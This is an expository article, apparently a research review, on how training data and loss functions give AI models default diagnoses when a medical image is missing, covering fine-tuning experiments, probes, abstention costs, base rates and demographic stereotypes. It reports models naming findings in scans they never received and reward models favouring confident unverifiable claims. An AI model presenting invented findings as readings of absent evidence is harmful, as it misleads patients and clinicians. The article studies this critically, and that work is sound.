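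Unlike selection in a model's training data, verification bias doesn't change the test itself. A SPECT scanner takes the same pictures whichever patients go on to have an angiogram, and only the published estimate of its accuracy is wrong. A model learns from the selected cases, so selection can change its answers. A better estimate of accuracy corrects the medical error, but it wouldn't change the model.

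The correction also needs numbers that AI developers rarely have. Begg and Greenes's method works because the researchers know that 200 patients tested positive and 800 tested negative, including patients whose results nobody verified. A developer may be able to count the images in a collection of mole photographs, but would also need a count of all the harmless moles that nobody photographed or published.

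The most important limit is that accuracy studies cover only tests that someone performed. If a blood sample never reaches the laboratory, there is no result, and the patient counts as neither positive nor negative. Sensitivity and specificity therefore do not indicate whether a model will answer when an image is missing, or what it will answer. The medical research gave no reason to expect that a single noun in the prompt could determine whether Claude Opus 4.7 named melanoma.

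The closest medical parallel is how expectation affects people who read tests. In the smear study, pathologists first read the slides under normal working conditions. Two pathologists then reread them separately, without knowing the setting or the woman's history, and settled any disagreements. In the referral group, where most women had disease, specificity rose from 60% to 77% on the second reading and sensitivity fell from 93% to 89%. In the screening group, specificity fell from 94% to 92% and sensitivity rose from 70% to 75%.

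Without the context, the pathologists reported abnormalities less often in the referral group and more often in the screening group. This would be expected if knowing the setting had pushed their readings toward disease in the referral group and toward health in the screening group. The use of two readers could account for some of the change, but it does not obviously explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. The readings show how a prior can influence the interpretation of evidence. They differ from a model's description of a missing slide because the pathologists always had a slide to interpret.

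## How does training turn a case mix into a default?

A model that cannot tell cases apart does best in training by giving each answer a probability equal to how often that answer is correct. This is the simplest way for a case mix to become a default. Experiments on image classifiers and one language model support parts of this explanation. A theory covers vision-language models with a missing image, but nobody appears to have tested it by changing the share of sick patients in the training data.

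### The best prediction without an input

During training, a model makes predictions on examples with known answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. Classifiers and language models mostly use cross-entropy loss, which for each example equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%.

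Now suppose the model has to make the same prediction for every input. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) call the single prediction with the lowest average loss over the training set the "optimal constant solution".

Suppose 60% of the cases in a collection have a disease, as in the earlier example of a clinic that buys a model. If the model gives every case the same probability *q* of disease, its average loss is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*).

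| Probability of disease given to every case | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.82 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.98 |

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.6/*q* = 0.4/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.6. With any number of possible answers, the optimal constant solution under cross-entropy gives each answer its share of the training labels. Predicting the clinic's true prevalence of 5% would give a higher training loss than predicting 60%, although 5% is right for the clinic.

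The default also depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict the reward for each action. The reward was +1 for choosing the right category, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In the collection above, always naming the disease would earn an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, always answering "healthy" would earn −2, and abstaining would earn 0. A network that chose the action with the highest average reward would therefore abstain, even though 60% of the cases have the disease.

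### Do networks fall back on it?

Kang and colleagues tested whether networks return to the optimal constant solution when an input is unlike their training data. They used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches for networks trained on photographs, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily it could do this, the closer the networks' predictions usually were to the optimal constant solution.

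Some of these tests are weaker evidence than they look. CIFAR-10, one of the image sets, has equal numbers of pictures in ten categories, so its optimal constant solution gives each category 10%. A network that drifts toward those shares looks the same as one that is just becoming less certain.

The networks that predicted rewards provide a better test. On CIFAR-10, the average reward for naming any one category is −3.5, because such a guess is right a tenth of the time. As the pictures became noisier, the predicted rewards moved toward −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining, and the networks abstained more often. Ordinary classifiers given the same option hardly ever used it, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training. But Kang and colleagues did not test whether changing the label shares within a dataset changes the fallback.

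The researchers attribute this to how a network processes an input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, then usually adds learned constants called bias terms (the name has nothing to do with prejudice). The weights respond mainly to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input has fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the constants determine more of the output. When the researchers calculated what the final layers would produce from a signal of zero, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution.

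The label shares may end up in the constants because networks learn the shares first. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) found that networks early in training gave nearly the same output for every input, and that this output matched the average answer. The networks learned to tell the inputs apart only later. The researchers proved this for a simplified kind of network with bias terms and observed it in image classifiers. People who learned the same categories over three days showed a similar early phase.

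Rubruck and colleagues also found that the early phase occurs in networks without bias terms, because features that most inputs share can have the same effect. In their simplified network, the more an input resembles the average training input, the more strongly it pushes the output toward the average answer. A scan with its lesion erased still resembles a typical scan much more than a grey rectangle does. This might help explain why models reported erased lesions but not lesions in grey rectangles, although those models were far more complicated than the network in the proof.

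### When the fallback fails

The constants need not match the case mix exactly. Kang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network with one bias term, the constant depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the two answers. It reflects the mix of labels in the whole collection only if these borderline examples have a similar mix. If the healthy people in a medical collection are obviously healthy and the borderline cases are mostly mild disease, the default could lean further toward disease than the case mix does.

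Some unfamiliar inputs also move predictions away from the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues found this with images of handwritten digits that they had altered to fool the network. The alterations made the signal larger in the later layers.

The other exception was a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates toward the optimal constant solution, but adding speckled noise raised them. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A medical classifier could make a similar mistake if noise resembled a sign of disease. The RAD-DINO classifier's findings in the cat photograph are therefore hard to interpret, because it may have fallen back on its training labels or responded to something in the photograph that resembled disease.

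Networks do not always become cautious far from their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews an older proof that a common type, the ReLU network, can become arbitrarily confident there. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a straight-line rule in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the output can keep growing as the input moves further away. This does not contradict the experiments, because the pixel values in a real image have a limited range. Networks tend to return to the label shares, but the proof means this is not guaranteed.

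### Which training examples set a language model's default?

The optimal constant solution for a language model is to give each word a probability equal to its frequency, whatever the input, so "the" would be a more likely output than a diagnosis such as "melanoma". Older language models stored some of this frequency information in a constant. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, removed one bias term from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the smallest version, the gap between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text grew from 0.14 to 0.83 (measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions). In the two largest versions, it grew only from 0.14 to 0.17, so larger models may handle frequency elsewhere.

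When an image is missing, a model can still use the question, and the useful default is the best guess for that kind of question. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model learns this guess mainly from fine-tuning examples that are unfamiliar to it. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the task they want it to do. If a fine-tuning question concerns something the model already knows, the model can reduce its loss by using that knowledge. If the question is unfamiliar, the best the model can do is match its probabilities to how often each answer occurs for such questions. According to the proposal, it makes the same guess when it meets an unfamiliar question later.

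To test this, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, varying only how the training treated certain answers. They used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test and short questions from TriviaQA.

| Type of training | What the researchers set | Responses as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, from example answers | Unfamiliar examples had A, B, C and D equally often | Approached equal shares of the four letters |
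| Multiple choice, from example answers | Unfamiliar examples had B half the time and C half the time | Approached half B and half C |
| Trivia, from example answers | Unfamiliar examples had their true answers | More wrong answers |
| Trivia, from example answers | Unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" | More "I don't know" |
| Both, from rewards | Abstaining earned the same as a wrong answer | More guesses |
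| Both, from rewards | Abstaining earned more than a wrong answer | More abstentions |

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how familiar each question was to the model. A multiple-choice question was unfamiliar if the original model assigned the right answer a probability below about 70%, and a trivia question was unfamiliar if more than 6 of the model's 12 attempts were wrong. For multiple choice, they fine-tuned on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

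In the second row of the table, the familiar examples still had all four letters equally often, so B and C each made up only 37.5% of the whole training set. The model's answers to unfamiliar questions approached 50% for each of those letters, which matches their share among the unfamiliar examples. If the default had followed the whole set, the answers should have approached 37.5% for each.

A control with the trivia questions supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained another copy of the model with as many "I don't know" labels as before, but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions. This copy did not abstain more as the questions became less familiar. Including that many abstentions in the training data was therefore not enough to make abstention the default for things the model did not know, because they also had to be attached to unfamiliar questions.

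The case mix alone does not determine a default, even in a simple task. In the reward experiments, a correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a blind guess among four options would average 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. This is better than abstaining if abstaining scores −3, but worse if it scores 0. The models learned to guess in the first case and to abstain in the second, although the questions and correct answers were the same.

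This is the strongest causal evidence on how training sets a default, because the researchers changed the training and the default changed with it. But the evidence comes from one small model and from questions it lacked the knowledge to answer. A question with a missing image is different, since the model may know a lot about the disease and lack only the picture. Kang and colleagues also note that they tested models fine-tuned for a single purpose, and that their account explains little about partly familiar questions.

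If the account extends to medical images, the cases that most affect the default would be those the model cannot work out during fine-tuning. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 800 easy cases, half of them with disease, and 200 hard cases, 90% of them with disease. Disease makes up 58% of the whole set, but a default that followed the hard cases would be a 90% chance of disease. Unusual cases from journals could then affect the default far out of proportion to their number. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

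### How rewards and common associations can change the default

Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers during training, and reward models have defaults too. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. These models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general if the unfamiliar examples in their training were all correct, and low scores if those examples were all wrong.

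A reward model's training data affected the accuracy of the models trained on its scores. The researchers trained Llama 2 to write short biographies and plot summaries, using one of two reward models. The first had trained on text from GPT-3.5, which included true facts the reward model had no way to check, and it overrated unfamiliar claims. The second had trained on samples from Llama 2 itself, in which unfamiliar topics mostly led to errors. On average, 53% of the facts in a biography were true after training with the first reward model, and 64% with the second. For plot summaries, the shares were 54% and 80%.

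A medical reward model could develop the same fault if it learned from expert reports full of findings that it could not verify in the image. It might then give high scores to any confident finding, including invented ones. Nobody has shown that this happened to any of the models that describe missing scans, but it is one way training could shift a default toward disease without changing the case mix.

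Common associations from pretraining may also shape a model's answer, even when the prompt contains evidence against them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who wants to take a car to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there, perhaps because text usually links short distances with walking. On the paper's 500 everyday questions with similar traps, four models had error rates from 3.6% to 36.4%.

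They also derive a formula in which the more common association prevails. But their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change which of the two associations is more plausible, so the result largely follows from that assumption. The experiments show that models can overlook decisive evidence, which fits the theory. But because the experiments did not change any training data, they cannot show that the frequencies in that data were the cause.

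### When declining is the default

A model can also decline to answer by default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers identified groups of internal signals and changed them to test their effects. One group, active by default, made the model reply that it had too little information. Signals associated with familiar people or topics suppressed this group. This happened when someone asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, and Claude named his sport. The group stayed active for a question about an unknown "Michael Batkin", so Claude declined to answer.

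The researchers then switched on the "known answer" signals for Michael Batkin, and Claude quite consistently made up the answer that he played chess. Turning down the "can't answer" signals had a similar effect. These experiments give causal evidence about the finished model, but they do not show which training examples produced this mechanism. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

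The same kind of switch can misfire if the model recognizes a name but has little other information about the person. Something similar might explain why Claude Opus 4.7 always declined to diagnose a missing mole until the prompt described a 65-year-old white man. The description could have made the question resemble one the model could answer, which would have suppressed the refusal and led to a default diagnosis. This is speculation, since Opus 4.7 is a different model and nobody has traced its answer to that prompt.

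### How much does ignoring the image cost?

For vision-language models, Ahmed and colleagues offer a two-part mathematical explanation. The first part compares the lowest average loss a model can reach when it uses the image with the lowest it can reach when it ignores it.

Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. A model that uses everything does best by giving each answer its true probability given the question and the image. Its average loss is then the uncertainty about the answer that still remains, written H(*A* | *Q*, *V*). A model that ignores the image does best by giving each answer its share among training examples with that question, and its average loss is H(*A* | *Q*). The difference is

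H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. So the best image-free answer is the optimal constant solution worked out separately for each question.

A model can ignore the image and still have a low training loss. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question, so a model that reads it perfectly has a loss of zero. Ignoring the image raises the average loss per question to 0.69 if half the training answers are yes, 0.33 if 90% are, and 0.06 if 99% are. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes this risk with chest X-rays, where a model can learn that certain phrasings are almost always followed by "yes".

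Ahmed and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in questions from ten domains. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models gave the right answer without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. The 46.1% figure probably overstates how much the questions reveal about their answers, because five models have five chances to guess correctly. The researchers also point out that these results do not directly measure the information in the formula.

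A model that uses the image can still reach a lower loss if the image adds any information, so the proof does not show that a model will end up ignoring it. Ahmed and colleagues argue that training may nevertheless favour the text, because the language part of the model is already good at predicting answers before it sees any images. It therefore makes few errors from which the model could learn to use the image.

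Ignoring images also cannot explain every default. Qwen3-VL-32B used the radiographs it received, yet it still reported some findings when none was attached.

### Does the model fill in the missing image?

If a model does read images and every training question comes with the right one, the loss depends only on what the model does when it has that image. Two such models could have the same training loss even if, without an image, one always abstained and the other always named melanoma.

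This part of the argument is sound, but its premise may not hold for real models. Developers may already include blank or mismatched images in training, and outsiders usually cannot check. Vision-language models also learn from plain text, which can include case reports that describe scans without showing them. A model may therefore have been trained extensively on writing about images it was not given.

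Ahmed and colleagues then add an assumption. Suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for the question. In symbols, where ∅ means that there is no image,

*p*(*a* | *q*, ∅) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*) d*v*.

Here *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) is the probability of answer *a* if the model receives question *q* and image *v*, and *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is how likely the model considers that image, given the question. The integral averages the answer's probability over all possible images, weighting each image by its likelihood. The researchers argue that images get into collections because they show something noteworthy, so this average would lean toward alarming findings. They do not prove that models do any of this, and they did not measure the mix of images used to train the models they discuss.

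They also replace the average with the answer for the single most likely image, which can change the prediction substantially. Suppose half the mole pictures in a collection show melanoma, 30% harmless moles and 20% other cancers. A model that averaged over them and picked its answers in proportion to their probability would name melanoma in about half its runs, while one that always filled in the most likely picture would name it almost every time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses when researchers asked 200 times about the same missing picture, which fits averaging, or filling in a different picture each time, better than filling in the same picture every time.

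If the model reads images accurately and its assumed mix of images matches the training data, the average equals the share of each answer among training examples with that question. A model that ignored images would give the same shares. Either kind of model can therefore produce a default distribution that matches the case mix, and counting diagnoses would not distinguish them.

The two routes would give different results if a model's training text and images had different case mixes. For moles, the default could be a harmless mole if it came from text and melanoma if it came from a filled-in image. This might partly explain why GPT-5.4 often named harmless moles while Gemini 3 Pro often named melanoma, but the training data needed to check this are not public.

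### Looking for a false image inside the model

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside models to try to separate the two routes. It proposes that some mirages come from text bias, in which the model answers from patterns in the wording, and others from a false internal image, in which the model forms a representation like the one a real picture would produce.

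The researchers asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, the same questions with and without images. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the same model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model said it could not answer without the image. They also reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the wording changed the label, so that they could compare nearly identical questions about the same image.

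They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from a model's internal activity while it has the image. They also trained a classifier on the text of the responses alone, to check whether the wording was enough to predict the label. The table shows how accurately the simplest probes predicted the label from the models' main internal signal after training on the matched pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

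| Question set | Ovis: probe | Ovis: text only | Qwen: probe | Qwen: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes did best on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages there come mostly from false images, while the other sets mix the two mechanisms, which makes the signal harder to find. For Ovis, using the question's text instead of just "What is the answer?" raised the average log probability of the right answer by 1.20 in MMMU-Pro and 0.30 in MedXpertQA, but lowered it by 0.41 in VQA-RAD. The researchers argue that the model must therefore be getting its VQA-RAD answers from something other than the question's text.

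Another of their arguments is weaker. They had GPT-5-mini judge which questions a person would need the image to answer. In VQA-RAD, 98% of the mirage-like responses were to such questions, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. But 99% of the other VQA-RAD responses were also to such questions, so the high figure reflects the question set and does not distinguish mirages from other responses. Training probes only on questions judged to need the image also did not make the probes more accurate on MMMU-Pro or MedXpertQA, as it should have if this restriction had separated the two mechanisms.

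The labels are also uncertain. A model might read a clear chest film correctly and, without the film, guess that the lungs are clear. Its two responses would match and be labeled mirage-like, even though the model used the image for the first one.

Some probes scored as high as 97.4% on VQA-RAD, but they used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image. The labels also came from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, which made the probes' task easier. Their high accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that the model forms a false image.

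Ben-Levi and colleagues say their central claim is correlational and the two mechanisms are a hypothesis. To test that hypothesis, researchers would have to change the suspected internal signals and see whether the mirages changed, as Anthropic did with the "can't answer" signals. The distinction between the mechanisms would matter to developers because removing misleading patterns from text might reduce text bias but leave false images in place.

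### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only the share of diseased cases in a model's training data and then counted its diagnoses with the image missing. The fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues come closest because they changed the shares of answers, but those answers were letters and trivia. Ahmed and colleagues added training examples for vision-language models in which the correct response to a blank or wrong image was to decline. This made mirages much rarer, so training can affect whether a model answers, but the result does not show what determines which disease the model names.

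Gurram and colleagues also trained their own models and gave one of them additional unedited images. They wanted to see whether models relied on the lesion itself, and did not use the training to test how the share of diseased cases affects answers without an image.

Comparing existing models cannot replace the missing experiment. A model trained on more pictures of disease was probably also trained with different questions, instructions and rewards, any of which could have changed its default.

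## When is a default conclusion harmful?

A default diagnosis does harm when someone treats it as a reading of the patient's own scan and acts on it or stops investigating. Choosing a different default only changes which patients the error hurts.

### The arithmetic of a constant answer

A model that names the disease for every patient identifies everyone who is sick but clears nobody who is healthy, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. If it always answers "normal", its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%. If it names the disease at random in 30% of runs, its sensitivity is 30% and its specificity is 70%. The two add up to 100% in each case because sick and healthy patients are equally likely to be told they have the disease.

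A test whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 provides no overall information, according to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*. The standard measure is Youden's index, proposed in 1950, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a constant answer. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) gives a matching rule of thumb that a diagnostic test needs a sum above 1. In Bayes' rule, a constant answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

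When the evidence is missing, changing a model's default diagnosis only trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse. At 5% prevalence there are 19 healthy people for every sick one, so a model that names the disease more often raises 19 false alarms for each extra case it catches, compared with one at 50% prevalence.

For real tests too, the number of extra false positives for each extra case found depends on prevalence. In *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012) compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis. One was 7 percentage points more sensitive and 13 points less specific than the other. In the United States, where about 5% of people had the infection, switching to the more sensitive test would produce about 38 extra false positives for each extra case found. In Ivory Coast, where about 55% had it,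 the switch would produce 1.5. They conclude that health services should set test thresholds locally, which also counts against giving a model one default for every clinic.

Youden's index treats false alarms and missed cases as equally important. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* points out that this is appropriate only if the two errors are about equally harmful, so a comparison of policies has to state how much harm it assigns to each outcome. Suppose the images of 1,000 patients failed to arrive, and 50 of these patients have the disease. In invented units of harm, a false alarm counts as 1, a missed case as 20 and a repeat request as 0.1. Suppose also that everyone answers the request and that the model then reads the images with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

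| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost of requests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "disease" | 0 | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Always "normal" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Abstain and ask again | 5 | 95 | 100 | 295 |

Accuracy is a poor way to rank these policies. "Always normal" is correct for 95% of the patients but misses every case, while the model that waits for the images is correct for only 90%.

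With the other penalties fixed, asking again gives the lowest total penalty when the penalty for a missed case is between about 4 and 151 units. Below that range it is better to treat everyone as healthy, and above it to treat everyone as sick, because even a good reader misses five people. But a clinic could adopt either of those policies without a model.

Abstention does more harm if some people never send the image again. If 30% of those asked don't, and the sick people among them count as missed cases, the total rises from 295 to about 537. It would exceed the total for "always disease" only if more than four in five failed to reply.

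### Three policies for a missing image

The simplest policy is to always abstain. It works best in the case in the table, where the image exists and asking for it again takes little effort. Abstaining also makes the fault visible, so somebody can fix the upload. The main objections are that the evidence can't always be recovered, and that a model trained to abstain may start abstaining even when it has the evidence it needs.

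Abstaining might mainly harm people with unusual diseases. *MoBayes* (2026) tested a language model acting as a doctor on cases from 49 diseases. The model abstained more often on the rare diseases than on the common ones, and was less accurate on the rare cases it did diagnose. These abstentions were not responses to a missing image, so they are a reason to limit abstaining to cases where evidence is missing, but they do not justify naming a disease without evidence.

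Another policy is to assume the dangerous condition is present until a test excludes it. This makes most sense when a missed case can be fatal. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, cite an estimate of 370,000 deaths related to blood clots in the veins in six European countries in one year. Sudden fatal pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, caused 34% of these deaths, and doctors had diagnosed clots before death in only 7% of the 370,000 cases, so a doctor who suspects a clot has good reason to order a scan even if it will probably be clear.

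The doctor's assumption, however, leads to a test. A model that reports melanoma from a picture it never received presents its assumption as a result, so the user may think the test has already been done. Even an assumption that leads to a test has drawbacks. Heston and Hwang mention unnecessary imaging, lost hospital capacity and the overdiagnosis of small clots.

The policy also requires a good list of conditions to exclude, which language models often fail to produce. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 published cases. Each model failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Yet they reached the correct final diagnosis in over 90% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026). A model that reaches the right diagnosis once it has the evidence can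 therefore still be poor at listing the alternatives beforehand.

The remaining policy is to *state the population's base rate and label it as a base rate*. A reply might explain that no picture arrived and then give the share of moles that ever become melanomas. That is true, and it may calm someone who would otherwise worry until the next day. Doctors do something similar when they estimate a patient's prior, which they call the pre-test probability. For pulmonary embolism, international guidelines include the revised Geneva score, which adds up points for findings such as a previous clot, recent surgery and a fast heart rate.

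One objection is that people handle base rates badly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but people who neglect the base rate will expect far more.

A model can also easily quote a rate for the wrong population. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US government's cancer statistics programme, gives a rate of 22.3 new melanomas per 100,000 people a year. That rate covers the general population, most of whom have no worrying mole, so it would falsely reassure someone whose mole has started to bleed.

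A model could combine these policies. It could decline to diagnose the mole, quote a published rate for a named population, and list the warning signs that warrant seeing a doctor, without suggesting that it had seen the mole.

### Do models know the base rates?

Language models are not yet a reliable source of base rates, although most of the evidence comes from older models. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with ten sets of US population statistics on subjects such as health, income and crime. They asked each question in two ways. In the first, they asked, for example, whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and took the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its estimate. In the second, they asked the model directly how likely it was.

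A score of 0 meant the model did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real figures. For questions that specified one characteristic, such as age, the best average score was 22 with the indirect method and 41 with the direct one. For questions that specified two to five characteristics, the best averages were 17 and 33. The indirect method resembles inferring a prior from the distribution of a model's default answers, so a model may be able to estimate how common a disease is more accurately than its default diagnoses suggest.

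Even the direct estimates were poor. On the questions given to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, always answering with the national average, whatever the person's characteristics, would have scored 46, and no model did noticeably better. Plečko and colleagues then let GPT-4.1 search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. A developer who wants a model to quote base rates would do better to supply a checked table than to rely on its memory or searches.

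A model can make poor estimates even when it has plenty of information about the patient. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. Of these patients, 43% had sepsis, 16% had an abnormal heart rhythm and 11% had heart failure. The probability of "yes" in the models' output always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, and it separated sick from healthy patients no better than chance. Asking the models for a percentage in words worked hardly any better, while a conventional statistical model trained on the same records did much better.

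In the most recent test, Heston and Hwang asked Claude Opus 4.8 how many points each part of the revised Geneva score should be worth, without naming the score. The model gave the published points all 20 times. They then described 384 imaginary patients, covering every combination of the findings, and asked whether each patient's risk was low, intermediate or high. The model agreed with the score on 62.6% of patients when the prompt listed only the findings that were present, but on 41.7% when it also listed the absent ones.

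With the longer list, the model gave a low rating to 24.2% of the patients whom the score puts at high risk, compared with 1.4% with the shorter list. In 2% to 3% of comparisons, a patient with an additional risk factor got a lower rating, which is wrong under any system that adds points for each risk factor. These results show that a model can fail to apply a published rule that it has learned. They are not error rates for real patients, because the score only estimates risk and real patients would not be spread evenly over the 384 combinations.

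Doctors' accuracy is a low standard for judging models here. Healio's *Artificial intelligence accurately estimates diagnosis probabilities* (2023) reports that GPT-4's pre-test estimates for bacteria in the urine without symptoms were off by an average of 26.2 percentage points, and clinicians' by 32.2.

Models can make some use of the context they are given. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the written histories and image descriptions from 322 radiology quiz cases. Its three suggestions included the right diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt described the source as a quiz that favoured rare diseases, and fell to 59.9% when it described the setting as a primary care clinic. A sensible reader misled about the setting would also do worse. Fukushima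 and colleagues suggest giving models the disease rates of the region or hospital, though they did not test this.

### Calibrated prior or stereotype?

A default that differs by race, age or sex is not necessarily a prejudice, because some diseases, such as melanoma and sarcoidosis, are more common in some groups than in others. The default is a calibrated prior if it reflects those differences at their true size, and a stereotype if it exaggerates or invents them. Vohra concedes that the experiment with patient descriptions cannot distinguish between the two.

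The size of the difference provides some evidence. In the United States, Hena (2020), in *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology*, gives a prevalence of 141.4 per 100,000 for Black people and 49.8 for white people, a ratio of 2.8. By age 65, men develop melanoma at twice the rate of women, according to CancerNetwork's *Report Provides Latest Incidence and Survival Statistics for Melanoma*. The table compares these ratios with the odds that each model in Vohra's experiment named the disease. (For rare diseases, a ratio of rates and a ratio of odds are nearly the same.)

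| Comparison | Real ratio | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, white men against white women, age 65 | about 2 | 1.6 (40 and 30 runs) | about 300 (94 and 5 runs) |
| Sarcoidosis, Black women against white women, age 32 | about 2.8 (all ages, both sexes) | 3.0 (77 and 53 runs) | undefined (13 and 0 runs) |

GPT-5.4's differences are about the right size, unlike Claude's, though with only two comparisons this could be a coincidence.

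A model can get the difference between two groups about right and still be badly wrong about both. GPT-5.4's answers are far too high. Even among Black women, the group with the highest prevalence, Hena's figure is 178.5 per 100,000, or less than 0.2%. For 77% to be a fair estimate, a woman with sarcoidosis would have to be about 1,900 times as likely as one without it to ask about a chest X-ray.

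Conditions that affect groups equally make a cleaner test, because a calibrated prior should show no difference between them. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 invented were men, although men make up about half of real patients. For high blood pressure, 88% of the invented patients were men, compared with about 49% of real ones. GPT-4o did somewhat better, but it still invented too many men for 73% of the conditions and too many women for the rest.

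Models can also exaggerate a real difference. In US studies, about 64% of people with sarcoidosis are women. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4 invented sarcoidosis patients, 97% were women. For OLMo-7B, a small open model, the figure was 98%.

These experiments gave models a disease and counted the kinds of patients they invented, which is the reverse of diagnosing a given patient. A model could invent almost only women as sarcoidosis patients and still rarely diagnose sarcoidosis in a woman. The experiments are evidence of stereotyped associations, but not of the default diagnoses those associations produce.

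The training text does not fully account for the exaggeration. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) compared US disease rates, the racial terms near disease names in a large text collection, and the patients GPT-4 invented. Words for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms near the diseases, although Black people are about 12% of the US population. Some of those words may have referred to the colour. For sarcoidosis and several other diseases, GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients even more than the text did. It also overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, whom the text underrepresented.

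Another useful test would be to name the country in the prompt. In England, 53% of newly diagnosed sarcoidosis patients were men and 8.2% were Black, according to *Incidence, prevalence, and mortality of sarcoidosis in England*. A calibrated model should lean slightly toward women for the United States and slightly toward men for England, while a model relying on a fixed stereotype would give much the same answer for both.

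To settle the question for default diagnoses, researchers would need disease rates among people who send in such images, broken down by age, sex, race and country. They could then compare those rates with how often a model names each disease and with the probability it gives when asked directly.

Changing a model's internal signals would not show whether a default conclusion is harmful. Ahsan and colleagues removed references to sex from hospital notes about patients with anxiety, then inserted OLMo's internal signal for "male" or "female". The inserted signal affected whether the model judged a patient to be at risk of depression. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so this effect could be a harmful bias or could reflect the difference in diagnosis rates.

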